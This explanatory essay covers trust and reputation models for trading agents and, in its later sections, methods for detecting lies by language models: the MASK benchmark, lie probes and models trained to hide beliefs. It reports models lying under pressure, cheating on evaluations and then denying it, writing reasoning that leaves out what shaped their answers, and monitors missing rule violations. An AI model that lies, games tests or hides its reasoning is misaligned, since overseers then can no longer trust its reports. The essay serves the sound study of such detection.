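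The shop keeps a reliability figure for each subject. In Debenham and Sierra, in *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners*, the example is a trader who is believable about delivering good cheese but not about who supplies his wine. After checking a statement about subject k, the shop updates its figure for every subject j:

new R_j = (1 − ν) × old R_j + ν × observed reliability × Sim(j, k)

Here ν is the learning rate. With ν = 0.2 and an old figure of 0.8, the courier's figure for road conditions falls to 0.74.

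As printed, this formula has a serious fault. For an unrelated subject, Sim is close to zero and the second term disappears, so the old figure simply shrinks. If the courier made ten perfectly accurate statements about the roads, its reliability on the price of fish would fall from 0.8 to below 0.1. The similarity should reduce the learning rate instead:

new R_j = (1 − ν × Sim) × old R_j + ν × Sim × observed reliability

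A statement about roads would then have no effect on the figure for fish.

Debenham and Sierra also stop weak information from replacing strong information. If a trusted agent says that interest rates will rise by 1% and a very unreliable one then says 0.5%, the trustor ignores the second message unless it would make the trustor's estimate more informative. The drawback is that the trustor will sometimes ignore a correction because it came from a source with a poor record.

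Like validity, reliability combines sincerity with competence, so an honest mistake lowers it just as a lie would.

### Bad luck counted as bad faith

In the game with announced moves, an agent can always make the move it announced, so every broken announcement is the agent's own choice. That makes "honesty" a reasonable name for e/n in the game. The name suits couriers less well, because a courier can miss a promised delivery when a van breaks down. Honour has the same problem, because the outcome probabilities behind it do not record why a promise failed, although the architecture in Debenham and Sierra includes a separate component for capability.

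A shop with access to repair records could identify some of the failures that were not the courier's fault. Suppose a courier kept 80 of 100 promises and, according to independent records, unforeseeable breakdowns caused 15 of the 20 failures. Leaving out those 15 cases raises the share of promises kept from 80% to 94% (80/85). The shop should still count them when it predicts whether the next parcel will arrive.

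Some broken promises are never discovered. In *A Map of Trust Between Trading Partners*, a trader sells a case of apples at cost and asks the buyer to keep the price secret. Moments later, another agent asks for a quote on apples and rejects the normal market price. The first buyer then returns for a second case at the old price. The trader has good reason to suspect that the two have talked, but each event has an innocent explanation. If the trader recorded the promise as kept because it couldn't prove otherwise, the buyer's score would be too high. Debenham and Sierra instead keep a running estimate of leaked information that rises with each suspicious event, though the designer has to specify how suspicious each kind of event is.

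### Small promises before a large betrayal

A courier that plans to steal a valuable consignment has good reason to keep its promises until then. Suppose it delivers fifty parcels worth £20 each for a shop, then disappears with one worth £5,000. Its share of kept promises is 50/51, or 98%. Weighted by value, the share is only 17%, but neither figure could have helped the shop predict the theft, because both were 100% until it happened.

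Similarity between promises can make the problem worse. In a hierarchy of goods, cheap and expensive phones are close together, so fifty deliveries of cheap phones raise the shop's confidence that the courier will deliver expensive ones. But the courier has a stronger temptation to break the promise when the phone is expensive. As with Lam's threshold for lying, a record built at low stakes is weak evidence of what the agent will do at high stakes. The shop could treat the value of the goods as part of the promise and use evidence from one promise to judge another only when their values are similar.

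The agent hiring the courier can also limit what it puts at risk. If the courier earns £3 per delivery and expects a hundred more jobs, it would lose £300 in future earnings by cheating. It would therefore gain by stealing a £5,000 consignment, but not a £200 one.

Decay gives a dishonest agent another opportunity to cheat. Suppose that after several thefts the shop puts the chance of no delivery at 80%. With three outcomes, ν = 0.9 and ignorance as the limit, that estimate falls to 50% after ten quiet periods, even though the courier has delivered nothing in that time. Debenham and Sierra let the trustor choose a different limit for each agent, so the shop could use a more pessimistic one for a known thief.

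Schillo and colleagues did not test such strategies, because every agent in their experiment had a fixed probability of keeping its word. They left changes in behaviour over time and more strategic lying to later work. Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, lets the probability of telling the truth evolve. Agents in this model report their last move rather than announce their next one, and a defector can present itself as a cooperator. Babashov and Gini (2026), in *Trust-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents in the Iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, compare five trust mechanisms for learning agents that face deceptive opponents.

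### Promises that are easy to keep

An agent can raise its score by promising less, without changing what it does. Suppose one courier promises delivery by noon and succeeds 85% of the time. Another promises delivery by six and always succeeds, but only 60% of its parcels arrive by noon. The second courier keeps its promises more often, but a shop that needs its parcel by noon should hire the first.

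An agent can also exploit averages over many promises. Debenham and Sierra calculate an agent's overall honour by weighting its honour for each kind of promise by how likely it is to make that kind next. Suppose 95% of a courier's promises are to send a receipt, for which its honour is 0.98, and 5% are to handle fragile goods with care, for which its honour is 0.1. Its overall honour is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.94, which would badly mislead a customer with a crate of glasses. Weighting by the value at stake, or using only the figure for fragile goods, would prevent this.

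In the game with announced moves, the easiest promise to keep is to defect. An egoist who announces this every time and then does it has a perfect honesty score, but others can read the announcement and choose a different partner. The shop can likewise compare what the couriers promise as well as how often they keep their word. If it needs a parcel by noon, it should check how often each courier's parcels have arrived by noon, whatever time the courier promised.

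## Witness reports and the decision to trust

A shop that has never hired a particular courier has no record of its own, so it may ask the courier's other customers. Trust researchers use the term "witness" for an agent that reports its experience of another agent. A witness may not believe what it reports. A customer who is the courier's business partner may falsely say that the courier delivered 19 of 20 parcels on time, and a rival shop may give a false bad report to keep a good courier to itself. To learn about the courier's integrity from these reports, the shop therefore also has to judge the integrity of the witnesses.

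Good conduct in other matters doesn't show that a witness is sincere. In *DART*, Salehi-Abari and White describe a kind of collusion in which some agents deal fairly with everyone and then use the trust they have earned to recommend partners that cheat. An agent therefore needs to score a witness's dealings and its reports separately. The model in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence* (2014) updates trust in an agent both as a provider of services and as a source of information about others.

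### What an average hides

The simplest way to combine reports is to average them. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (2016) describes models that do this, some of which give recent reports more weight. Centeio Jorge and colleagues also compute an agent's integrity reputation as a plain average, so every witness has the same influence. Suppose three honest customers rate a courier's integrity at 0.3, and two of the courier's partners rate it at 1. The average is 0.58, so a shop that requires at least 0.5 would hire the courier.

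An average of ratings also ignores how much each witness has seen. If one customer reports that the courier kept 2 promises out of 2, and another that it kept 100 out of 200, the two success rates average 75%. Adding up the promises gives 102 out of 202, or about 50%. Some models in the review add up counts and use the totals to shape a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. Counts make better use of honest reports, but they let a liar gain more influence by inventing a large number of deliveries.

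### Learning which witnesses to believe

Yu and Singh, in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management* (2003), let each agent learn from experience how much weight to give each witness. They consider three ways in which a witness might distort a true rating x between 0 and 1:

- Complementary: the witness reports 1 − x.
- Exaggerated positive: it reports α + x − αx.
- Exaggerated negative: it reports x − αx/(1 − α).

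The coefficient α sets the degree of exaggeration. With α = 0.1, the reports are as follows.

| True rating | Complementary | Exaggerated positive | Exaggerated negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

A witness that inverts its ratings tells the truth about a middling courier, and one that exaggerates upwards hardly distorts its rating of an excellent courier. The shop can expose them only by comparing reports about couriers for which the distortion is large. (The paper allows any α between 0 and 1, but the formula for negative exaggeration gives ratings below zero once α exceeds 0.5.)

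The method itself has six steps.

1. The shop asks its neighbours in the network about the courier. A neighbour that has used the courier sends a testimony. One that has not may refer the shop to other agents.
2. Each testimony consists of three numbers that add up to 1: m(T), the belief that the courier is trustworthy; m(N), the belief that it is not; and m(U), the part that remains undecided. A witness calculates them from its latest dealings with the courier, as the shares it rated high, low and in between.
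3. The shop multiplies m(T) and m(N) by the weight it gives the witness, and adds what this removes to m(U). Every witness starts with a weight of 1.
4. The shop combines the testimonies by Dempster's rule. This multiplies every part of one testimony by every part of the other, drops the products that contradict each other, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. The shop deals with the courier and gives it a rating ρ of its own.
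6. The shop turns each testimony into a probability p that the courier is trustworthy, and multiplies the witness's weight by θ:

p = (m(T) + m(U)) / (1 + m(U))

θ = 1 − (1 − β)|p − ρ|

The designer chooses β, and lower values penalize errors more heavily. With β = 0.5, a witness loses a fraction of its weight equal to half the gap between its testimony and the shop's experience.

Witnesses may report only what they have experienced themselves. Otherwise the shop could hear about one bad delivery from five agents and count it five times.

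### One round of reweighting

Suppose the shop asks a bakery and a florist about a courier. Both have had good experiences with the courier, but the florist reports the opposite. The shop then hires the courier and rates it 0.9.

| | Bakery | Florist |
|---|---|---|
| m(T) | 0.8 | 0 |
| m(N) | 0 | 0.8 |
| m(U) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Probability p | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Gap from 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| New weight | 0.97 | 0.63 |

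Before hiring the courier, the shop had to combine two testimonies of equal weight. The bakery said the courier was trustworthy and the florist said the opposite, so Dempster's rule discards the product of their weights, 0.64. This leaves 0.16 for each side and 0.04 undecided. Dividing these three values by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, and the probability that the courier is trustworthy is 0.5.

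If the same two witnesses now send the same testimonies about another courier, the bakery's m(T) becomes 0.77 and the florist's m(N) becomes 0.51. The combined probability is then 0.69, so one round has moved the shop most of the way from indecision to the honest witness's view.

The bakery also lost some weight, although it was honest. Since θ is never above 1, a weight can never rise, and a florist that stops lying cannot win back what it has lost. Yu and Singh adapted their method from the weighted majority algorithm, which divides its prediction by the total of all the weights, so that only relative weights matter. In their version, lost weight adds to uncertainty, so a shop whose witnesses had all lost a little weight would become less sure about every courier, even if the witnesses were equally good.

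### What the simulations found

Yu and Singh tested the method on a simulated network of 100 agents. Ten inverted their ratings, ten exaggerated them upwards and ten downwards (both with α = 0.1), and the other 70 reported honestly. Ten agents chosen at random evaluated all the others. The rating error was the difference between the combined prediction and the evaluating agent's own rating.

The average error fell from 0.31 at the start to about 0.17 after 5,000 cycles, and to below 0.05 after 8,000. The average weight of the inverting witnesses fell from 1 to about 0.2 in the first 5,000 cycles, while the weights of the honest witnesses hardly changed. Going from one witness to six reduced the error after 5,000 cycles only from 0.20 to 0.17, which suggests that learning whom to believe matters more than asking more agents.

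These results are encouraging for cases where witnesses lie crudely and all the time. An agent that exaggerates with α = 0.1 is never off by more than about 0.1, so it does little harm and loses little weight. A witness that reports honestly on most couriers and lies only about its cousin's is harder to deal with. Yu and Singh assume that witnesses behave consistently, and acknowledge that an agent that lies only some of the time would lose less weight.

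The method also learns only from couriers that the shop hires. If the florist talks the shop out of hiring a good courier, the shop never finds out how that courier would have performed, so it gives the florist's reports as much weight as before. If the florist praises a bad courier and the shop hires it, the shop finds out at the first missed delivery. To catch slander, the shop has to hire a few couriers against its witnesses' advice.

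Comparing the reports with one another avoids this difficulty, because it needs no delivery. The BRS model, for example, discards ratings that differ significantly from the majority, on the assumption that the majority is right. This fails when most of the witnesses are colluding, since the honest ones are then the outliers. (Payments for matching reports have the same weakness.)

### A liar or a stricter judge

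A large gap between a report and the shop's experience may come from a lie or from different standards. In *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt treat both as inaccuracy. Their measure captures how useful a witness is to the agent that asked, and they say it does not reflect the witness's true honesty.

Ratings run from −1 to 1. If the witness's rating differs from the shop's by less than a tolerance threshold, the witness gets a credibility rating of 1 minus the difference. Otherwise, it gets −1. The shop averages these credibility ratings over time and ignores any witness whose average is zero or below.

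Suppose the tolerance is 0.5 and the shop rates a courier at 0.6. A witness that said 0.3 scores 0.7, and one that said 0 scores −1. If a witness scores 0.7 on one report and −1 on the next, its average with equal weights is −0.15, and the shop starts ignoring its reports. This can happen to an honest witness just because the courier performed unusually badly one day. A higher tolerance protects honest witnesses but also lets moderate liars keep the shop's trust. Huynh and colleagues advise choosing the tolerance according to how much performance normally varies and how much harm each kind of error does.

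The designer must also decide how to treat a witness with no history. A default credibility of 0 makes the shop ignore newcomers until they prove accurate, and a default of 1 makes it believe them until they prove inaccurate.

A listener cannot tell from the size of the gap whether a witness is lying. A bakery whose cakes arrived crushed may honestly rate a courier far lower than a bookshop would, and a witness that lies only slightly may stay within the tolerance. Similarly, in the framework of Salehi-Abari and White, a witness that honestly reports good experiences of an agent counts as uncooperative if that agent then treats the listener badly. If a courier looks after its large customers and neglects small ones, the large customers' honest reports would make them look like liars to the small ones.

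BLADE, the model in *Bayesian Reputation Modeling in E-Marketplaces Sensitive to Subjectivity*, reinterprets an unusual witness's ratings instead of discounting them. Suppose the shop has tried ten good couriers and ten bad ones, and the florist rated nine of the good ones and one of the bad ones as bad. If good and bad couriers are equally common, a courier the florist rates as bad has a 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, chance of being good. This makes the florist one of the shop's best sources, though a method that only lowers weights would have discarded its reports.

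This works equally well whether the florist lies or has the opposite taste, so the shop learns nothing from it about the florist's integrity. As with DEAR's correction, that matters if the florist's pattern of reporting changes. A lying florist that notices how the shop reads its reports can switch to telling the truth, and the shop will then believe the opposite.

In *Misleading Opinions Provided by Advisors* (2013), Fang, Bao and Zhang built a model to distinguish dishonesty from differences in subjective standards as causes of misleading reports. It gives each witness hidden variables for benevolence, integrity and competence, and represents differences in standards separately.

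| Method | What it uses | Can it tell a lie from a different standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and Singh | gap between testimony and later experience | no |
| Huynh and colleagues | size of the gap, against a tolerance | no, it treats a large gap as a lie |
| BLADE | pattern linking the witness's ratings to the shop's experience | no, but it can use either if the pattern is steady |
| Fang and colleagues | separate variables for honesty and subjectivity | designed to |

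Any such model needs evidence that strictness and lying would affect differently. A strict witness applies the same standard to every courier, whereas a lie usually serves some interest. If the bakery gives 0.3 to a stranger's courier that came ten minutes late and 0.9 to its cousin's courier that was just as late, strictness cannot explain the difference. The cousin's courier might have been better in some other respect, so the shop should also ask for details that do not depend on anyone's standards, such as arrival times and the number of damaged boxes.

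### Adding up ability, benevolence and integrity

Once the shop has an estimate of the courier's integrity, it still has to decide whether to hire it. A common approach is a weighted sum of the three factors from Mayer and colleagues:

score = w_A × ability + w_B × benevolence + w_I × integrity

where the weights add up to 1. Take weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, a pass mark of 0.6 for the total, and a rival rule that requires at least 0.5 on every factor.

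| | Ability | Benevolence | Integrity | Weighted sum | At least 0.5 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast courier | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.675 | no |
| Steady courier | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.66 | yes |

The fast courier has the highest weighted sum because its ability makes up for its low integrity. It would score 0.615 and pass even with an integrity of zero.

Giving integrity more weight is a poor remedy. To make sure that no courier with an integrity below 0.5 can pass, however able and benevolent it is, the shop would need

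(1 − w_I) + 0.5 × w_I ≤ 0.6

so w_I would have to be at least 0.8. That would leave only 0.2 for ability and benevolence together, and the shop would hardly notice whether the courier could drive.

Adding scores makes sense when more of one quality compensates for less of another, as when a shop trades speed against price. Ability and integrity do not compensate for each other in this way in a delivery. If ability is the chance that the courier succeeds when it tries, and integrity is the chance that it tries, then the chance of a delivery is roughly their product, which is 0.19 for the fast courier and 0.48 for the steady one. I think the product is the better starting point for a single job, although it requires the shop to read its scores as probabilities, which many trust models do not justify.

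SOLUM, a trust model by Joana Urbano, Ana Paula Rocha and Eugénio Oliveira, also estimates ability, integrity and benevolence separately. How it combines them depends on the situation, including how far the relationship between the two agents has developed. This follows Mayer and colleagues, who expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship, before the trustor has learned much about the other party's benevolence.

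For illustration, such a rule might give a new relationship weights of 0.4 for ability, 0.1 for benevolence and 0.5 for integrity. The fast courier then scores 0.55 and the steady one 0.70, so the shop makes the safer choice. If the weights later become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the scores are 0.70 and 0.64, and the shop again chooses the fast courier despite its low integrity. Knowing the stage of the relationship helps to set the weights, but a designer who never wants to rely on a dishonest agent still needs to set a minimum for integrity.

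### What a threshold costs

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history of reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets for the context. An agent with an excellent overall reputation can therefore fall short of a delegator's threshold for a high-stakes task.

A threshold treats couriers at 0.49 and 0.51 very differently, which is hard to defend when the estimates are rough. The problem is worst for new couriers. Suppose the shop wants a courier that keeps at least 80% of its promises. If it starts with no opinion, so that every rate is equally likely, and has seen the courier keep n promises out of n, the probability that the true rate is above 80% is

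1 − 0.8^(n + 1)

After three kept promises this is 59%. A shop that wants to be 90% sure has to see ten kept in a row. A more lenient shop might accept a courier after three, when its average estimate, (n + 1)/(n + 2), reaches 80%. The table compares the two rules for a good courier that keeps 95% of its promises and a poor one that keeps 60%, assuming each promise is kept or broken independently of the others.

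| Rule | Good courier passes | Poor courier passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three kept out of three | 86% | 22% |
| Ten kept out of ten | 60% | 0.6% |

The strict rule keeps out nearly every poor courier, but four in ten good couriers break a promise during the trial and have to build a longer record. And if every shop waits for ten kept promises before hiring a courier, new couriers can never get the jobs they need to build a record.

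A weighted sum has the opposite fault, because it lets new couriers get work even if they are dishonest. If the shop knows nothing about the fast courier's integrity and enters 0.5, the total is 0.765 and the courier passes easily.

Witness reports can supply the missing evidence, but the decision then depends on how much the shop trusts the witness. Suppose the shop has seen three kept promises, and a bakery reports another eight kept and none broken. If the shop believes the bakery completely, it counts eleven kept promises, and the probability that the courier's rate is above 80% rises to 93%, which is enough for the strict shop. If it gives the bakery's reports half weight, it counts the equivalent of seven, and the probability is 83%, which is not enough.

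*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that agents collect signed credentials from one another, each for a specific context, instead of a single score. The shop could then ignore praise for the courier's furniture deliveries when it needs someone to carry cakes. The signature shows which agent vouched for the courier, so if the praise turns out to be false, the shop can give that agent's later reports less weight.

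The same proposal makes the threshold less abrupt by giving agents more freedom as they earn trust. Agents with little trust face limits on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while those with a strong reputation work with minimal intervention. A shop could give a new courier £20 parcels and ask for a scan at the door, so that it would lose little if the courier turned out to be dishonest. It should raise the limit slowly and check the courier again at each new level.

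## Comparing a language model's statements with its beliefs

If the courier runs on a large language model, even its owner cannot look up what it believes. A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Training spreads what the model learns over billions of numerical parameters, and none of them is an entry like `free(van1)`.

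The owner can give the model a table of bookings, but the table shows only what information the model received, not what it believes, since the model may overlook or misread a line. Belief elicitation refers to procedures for estimating what the model believes without relying on the statement being tested.

### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it measures | Access needed | Could the shop use it? |
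|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to neutral questions | what the model says when it has no apparent reason to mislead | a conversation without the pressure | rarely, because the courier always has something to gain from the shop |
| Agreement across rephrasings | whether those answers are stable | several separate conversations | partly, if the courier doesn't connect them |
| Internal activations | patterns in the numbers the model computes while it reads and writes | the running model's internals | no, unless the owner or an auditor does it |
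| Written reasoning | what the model writes before it answers | the owner's logs | only if the owner shares them unaltered |

The shop might try to avoid the first difficulty by questioning the same model through its maker's public service. That could reveal what the model has learned about bridges or traffic law. To find out whether the model believes the van is free, an auditor would also need the bookings and instructions the courier's owner has supplied, because that belief depends on them.

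### How MASK separates lies from errors

The most detailed test of this kind is MASK, built by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that many tests meant to measure honesty actually measure accuracy, so a model can appear more honest just by knowing more. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure.

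Every example concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) Scale Labs' *MASK* page describes how the test establishes a belief about a yes-or-no proposition:

1. The tester puts a direct, neutral question to the model three separate times. If the answers vary, the model has no stable belief.
2. If they agree, the tester asks two related questions, once each.
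3. If those answers fit the direct one, it counts as the model's belief. Otherwise the model has no belief on the matter.

The pressure comes from a separate prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to say something false. The prompts follow six patterns, with these shares in the private version of the test:

| Pattern | What the model faces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Situation-provided facts | private instructions state the facts but encourage a false story | 27% |
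| Known facts | a situation that makes a widely documented fact inconvenient | 20.6% |
| Continuations | a partial draft containing falsehoods, with a request to continue it | 20.6% |
| Disinformation | a request to produce misinformation | 12.4% |
| Doubling down | a challenge to a falsehood the model has already told | 11% |
| Fabricated statistics | an incentive to invent or alter figures | 8.4% |

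A courier would fit the first pattern if its instructions stated that its van was booked but required it to win the shop's job. For these prompts, MASK skips the neutral questions and assumes that the model believes what its instructions state.

Another language model, the judge, then reads each response and records the answer that response gives to the proposition. A program compares these answers. The possible outcomes for the question about poverty are as follows.

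| Belief | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5% | above 5% | honest | accurate |
| above 5% | not above 5% | lie | accurate |
| not above 5% | not above 5% | honest | inaccurate |
| not above 5% | above 5% | lie | inaccurate |
| none | either | not a lie | no belief |

In the third row the model is sincere but wrong, and in the fourth it lies but its statement happens to be true. A test that only checked statements against the facts would misclassify the third row as dishonest and the fourth as honest.

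The last row is more of a problem, because MASK does not penalise a model for stating a figure when it has no view on it, which is bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The honesty score is the share of examples in which the model does not lie, so evasions and missing beliefs raise it, and an agent that refused to answer any question would score 100%. Scale Labs acknowledge this and put evasions and missing beliefs at roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model.

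Chance and question wording can both distort MASK's estimates of belief. If a model has no belief and answers every yes-or-no question at random, its three direct answers will agree a quarter of the time, and the two related answers will then fit a quarter of the time, so MASK would record a belief in one case out of sixteen. A model that leans one way and gives the same answer 90% of the time fails the first step in 27% of cases. Repeating an identical question detects only random variation. If its wording always tips the model towards "yes", the model will say "yes" all three times, and only the related questions can reveal the bias.

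The automatic judge also makes mistakes. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the judge's in 86.4% of cases. The test does not check whether the model intends to deceive anyone. Instead, its designers wrote situations in which a false statement could plausibly mislead somebody, and left out obvious fiction and prompts that might change the model's beliefs.

### What the scores show

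These are the lie rates that the 2025 paper reports for ten well-known models:

| Developer | Share of examples in which each model lied |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 33.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Meta | 28.0% for Llama 3.1 405B |
| DeepSeek | 42.9% for R1, 53.5% for V3 |
| OpenAI | 43.5% for GPT-4.5 Preview, 44.5% for GPT-4o, 48.6% for o3-mini |
| Google | 48.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash |
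| xAI | 63.0% for Grok 2 |

Evasion makes even the best of these models look better than it was. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of all examples, but if it evaded or had no belief in 30% of them, it lied in 38% of those where it committed itself.

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends more on how developers design and fine-tune a model than on its size. Later results support this. On the private version of the test, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3% for honesty when it reasons in writing first, and the highest score is 96.3%.

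These rates do not carry over directly to ordinary use. Contributors wrote the prompts adversarially against seven models, including versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Llama, so they are unusually likely to produce lies. The rates also depend on which examples are used. Llama 3.1 405B lied in 28% of the cases in the paper, but its private score of 61.4% implies a lie rate of about 39%.

The owner's instructions also affect how honest a model is. Ren and colleagues told models to be honest in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. This raised the honesty score of one small model, Llama-2-7B, by 12.2 percentage points, while adjusting its internal representations towards honesty raised the score by 6.6 points. Another courier company could add an instruction with the opposite effect, and the shop would never see it. A good MASK score for the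 underlying model is therefore weak evidence that the courier is honest.

### Asking a model whether it lied

An auditor can also question the model after it has made a statement. Ren and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, using a follow-up that took it out of the role it had been playing. When the model did not evade the question, its admissions and denials agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases. The agreement is not higher partly because models sometimes stay in the role.

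Newer models are less likely to admit cheating. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran five leading models 475 times each on hacking tasks. All five tried forbidden shortcuts, such as looking up answers online. When the testers asked about this, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

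Some of these failures may not be lies. AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone, and a model that did not consider its shortcut cheating could sincerely deny having cheated. An auditor would get clearer evidence by asking what the model did, such as whether it looked up the answer.

Another method, from Pacchiardi and colleagues in 2023, uses questions unrelated to the suspected lie. The auditor asks 50 yes-or-no questions and records how much more probable "yes" was than "no" for each. A classifier learns which patterns of 50 numbers tend to follow a lie. The method needs no access to the model's internals beyond those probabilities, so a shop could in principle use it on a courier whose owner disclosed them.

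### Reading activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on these numbers, using examples of honest and dishonest statements. A linear probe calculates

s = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w a list of weights learned from the examples, and b a constant. Each activation is multiplied by its weight, and the results are added up. With just two activations, h = (2, −1), w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.3, the score is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. If the threshold is 0.5, the probe flags the statement as a lie.

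The best-known example is the Apollo probe, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. They reported that it caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest text. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. When they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

Even with the original figure, a shop would get many false alarms. Suppose 100 of a courier's 10,000 statements are lies. A probe that catches 96% of lies and flags 1% of honest statements would catch 96 lies and raise 99 false alarms. With the corrected figure, it would catch 73 lies and raise the same number of false alarms, so only about 42% of the statements it flags would be lies.

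Cooney and colleagues also built their own probe, called Did-You-Lie. They instructed models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked each model whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activations at the word "yes" or "no". An honest model and one that denies its lie both answer "no", so the probe has to use some other difference between them.

A follow-up question does not always improve lie detection. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tested a variant that inserted both the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" before applying the probe. This made little difference overall. For Llama models, detection improved a great deal on one dataset, slightly on another and not at all on a third. For Qwen models, it became somewhat worse.

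### Lies on instruction and lies from training

Most tests of lie detectors use models that have been told to lie. *Did you lie?* compares this with lying that a model has learned in training. Learned lying is closer to what would worry an auditor about a courier with a hidden aim.

For lies on instruction, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models whose parameters are public, their four detectors worked better on more capable models. The best detector based on a single layer, applied to GLM 5.1, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector catches and the share of honest statements that it clears, so guessing gives 0.5.)

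Studying lies that a model was trained to tell requires a model that believes the opposite of what it says. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green may be lying, may have come to believe it, or may have learned the words as a reflex. A survey of seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Some published failures of lie detectors may therefore have occurred because the models were not lying.

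The researchers' own 13 models write out a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One has learned that the user is female. It uses feminine forms when the user asks it to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, but when the user asks whether it thinks they are male or female, it replies that it has no information.

To check that the belief was more than an automatic response, the researchers set new tasks in which the user's gender mattered only indirectly. Their models based on Qwen 3.6 used the trained belief in 78% of cases, and those based on Qwen 3.5 did so in 60%. An earlier model, which another group had trained to treat the user as female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

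Three of the detectors did much worse on these models than on instructed lies. The table gives median balanced accuracy and the chance that a detector scores a random lie higher than a random honest statement. Guessing would again give 0.5 for the latter.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: instructed | Balanced accuracy: trained | Ranking: instructed | Ranking: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
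| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's classifications were almost useless on lies that a model had been trained to tell, although its ranking of statements was still much better than chance. The threshold is apparently part of the problem, because the researchers had set it using ordinary text. An auditor could set a better one using statements that the same model is known to have made honestly.

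Cooney and colleagues then used instructions instead of fine-tuning to give models the same hidden belief about gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did poorly, so they seem unsuited to detecting this kind of lie. Did-You-Lie recovered to 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning had disturbed the signal it relies on.

Probes can also pick up something that merely accompanies lying in their training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies eight earlier probes to models playing characters with counterfactual views, and reports both role-play failures and spurious correlations. Role-play causes trouble because an actor can say "the sun goes round the earth", knowing it is false, without lying.

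Cooney and colleagues suggest reading several layers at once. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this with probes on six layers and reports more favourable results: the probes can detect sabotage and catch deception the model never puts into words. Such probes might not work on a courier whose training differed from their examples, given how far the three detectors' performance fell.

The auditor needs labelled lies as well as access to the model. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares detectors that see only the conversation with detectors that also see activations. It takes its examples from the Liars' Bench dataset, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition excludes statements that the model believes are false but that happen to be true, and lies the model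 tells without being instructed to.

### Written reasoning as evidence

The best detector of trained lies was another language model that read the tested model's reasoning as well as its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, but this is partly an artefact, because Cooney and colleagues had discarded training examples in which the reasoning did not reveal the hidden belief. Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, since proving that a model holds a contrary belief requires a way of detecting that belief first.

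Models often leave things that influenced their answers out of their stated reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic researchers put hints in test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often gave false justifications.

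Zaman and Srivastava replied in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The two findings are compatible. A courier's reasoning may honestly set out the steps to "deliver at eleven" without mentioning that its owner's note suggested eleven, and an auditor looking for the owner's influence would then miss it.

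Reading a model's reasoning can even lead a monitor to miss violations. In a security simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra broke the rules when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI has not said how many records this involved or why the monitor got worse, so it would be rash to generalise. In other experiments, reading the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone had not. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to oversee the most advanced models.

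### How a check can spoil its own evidence

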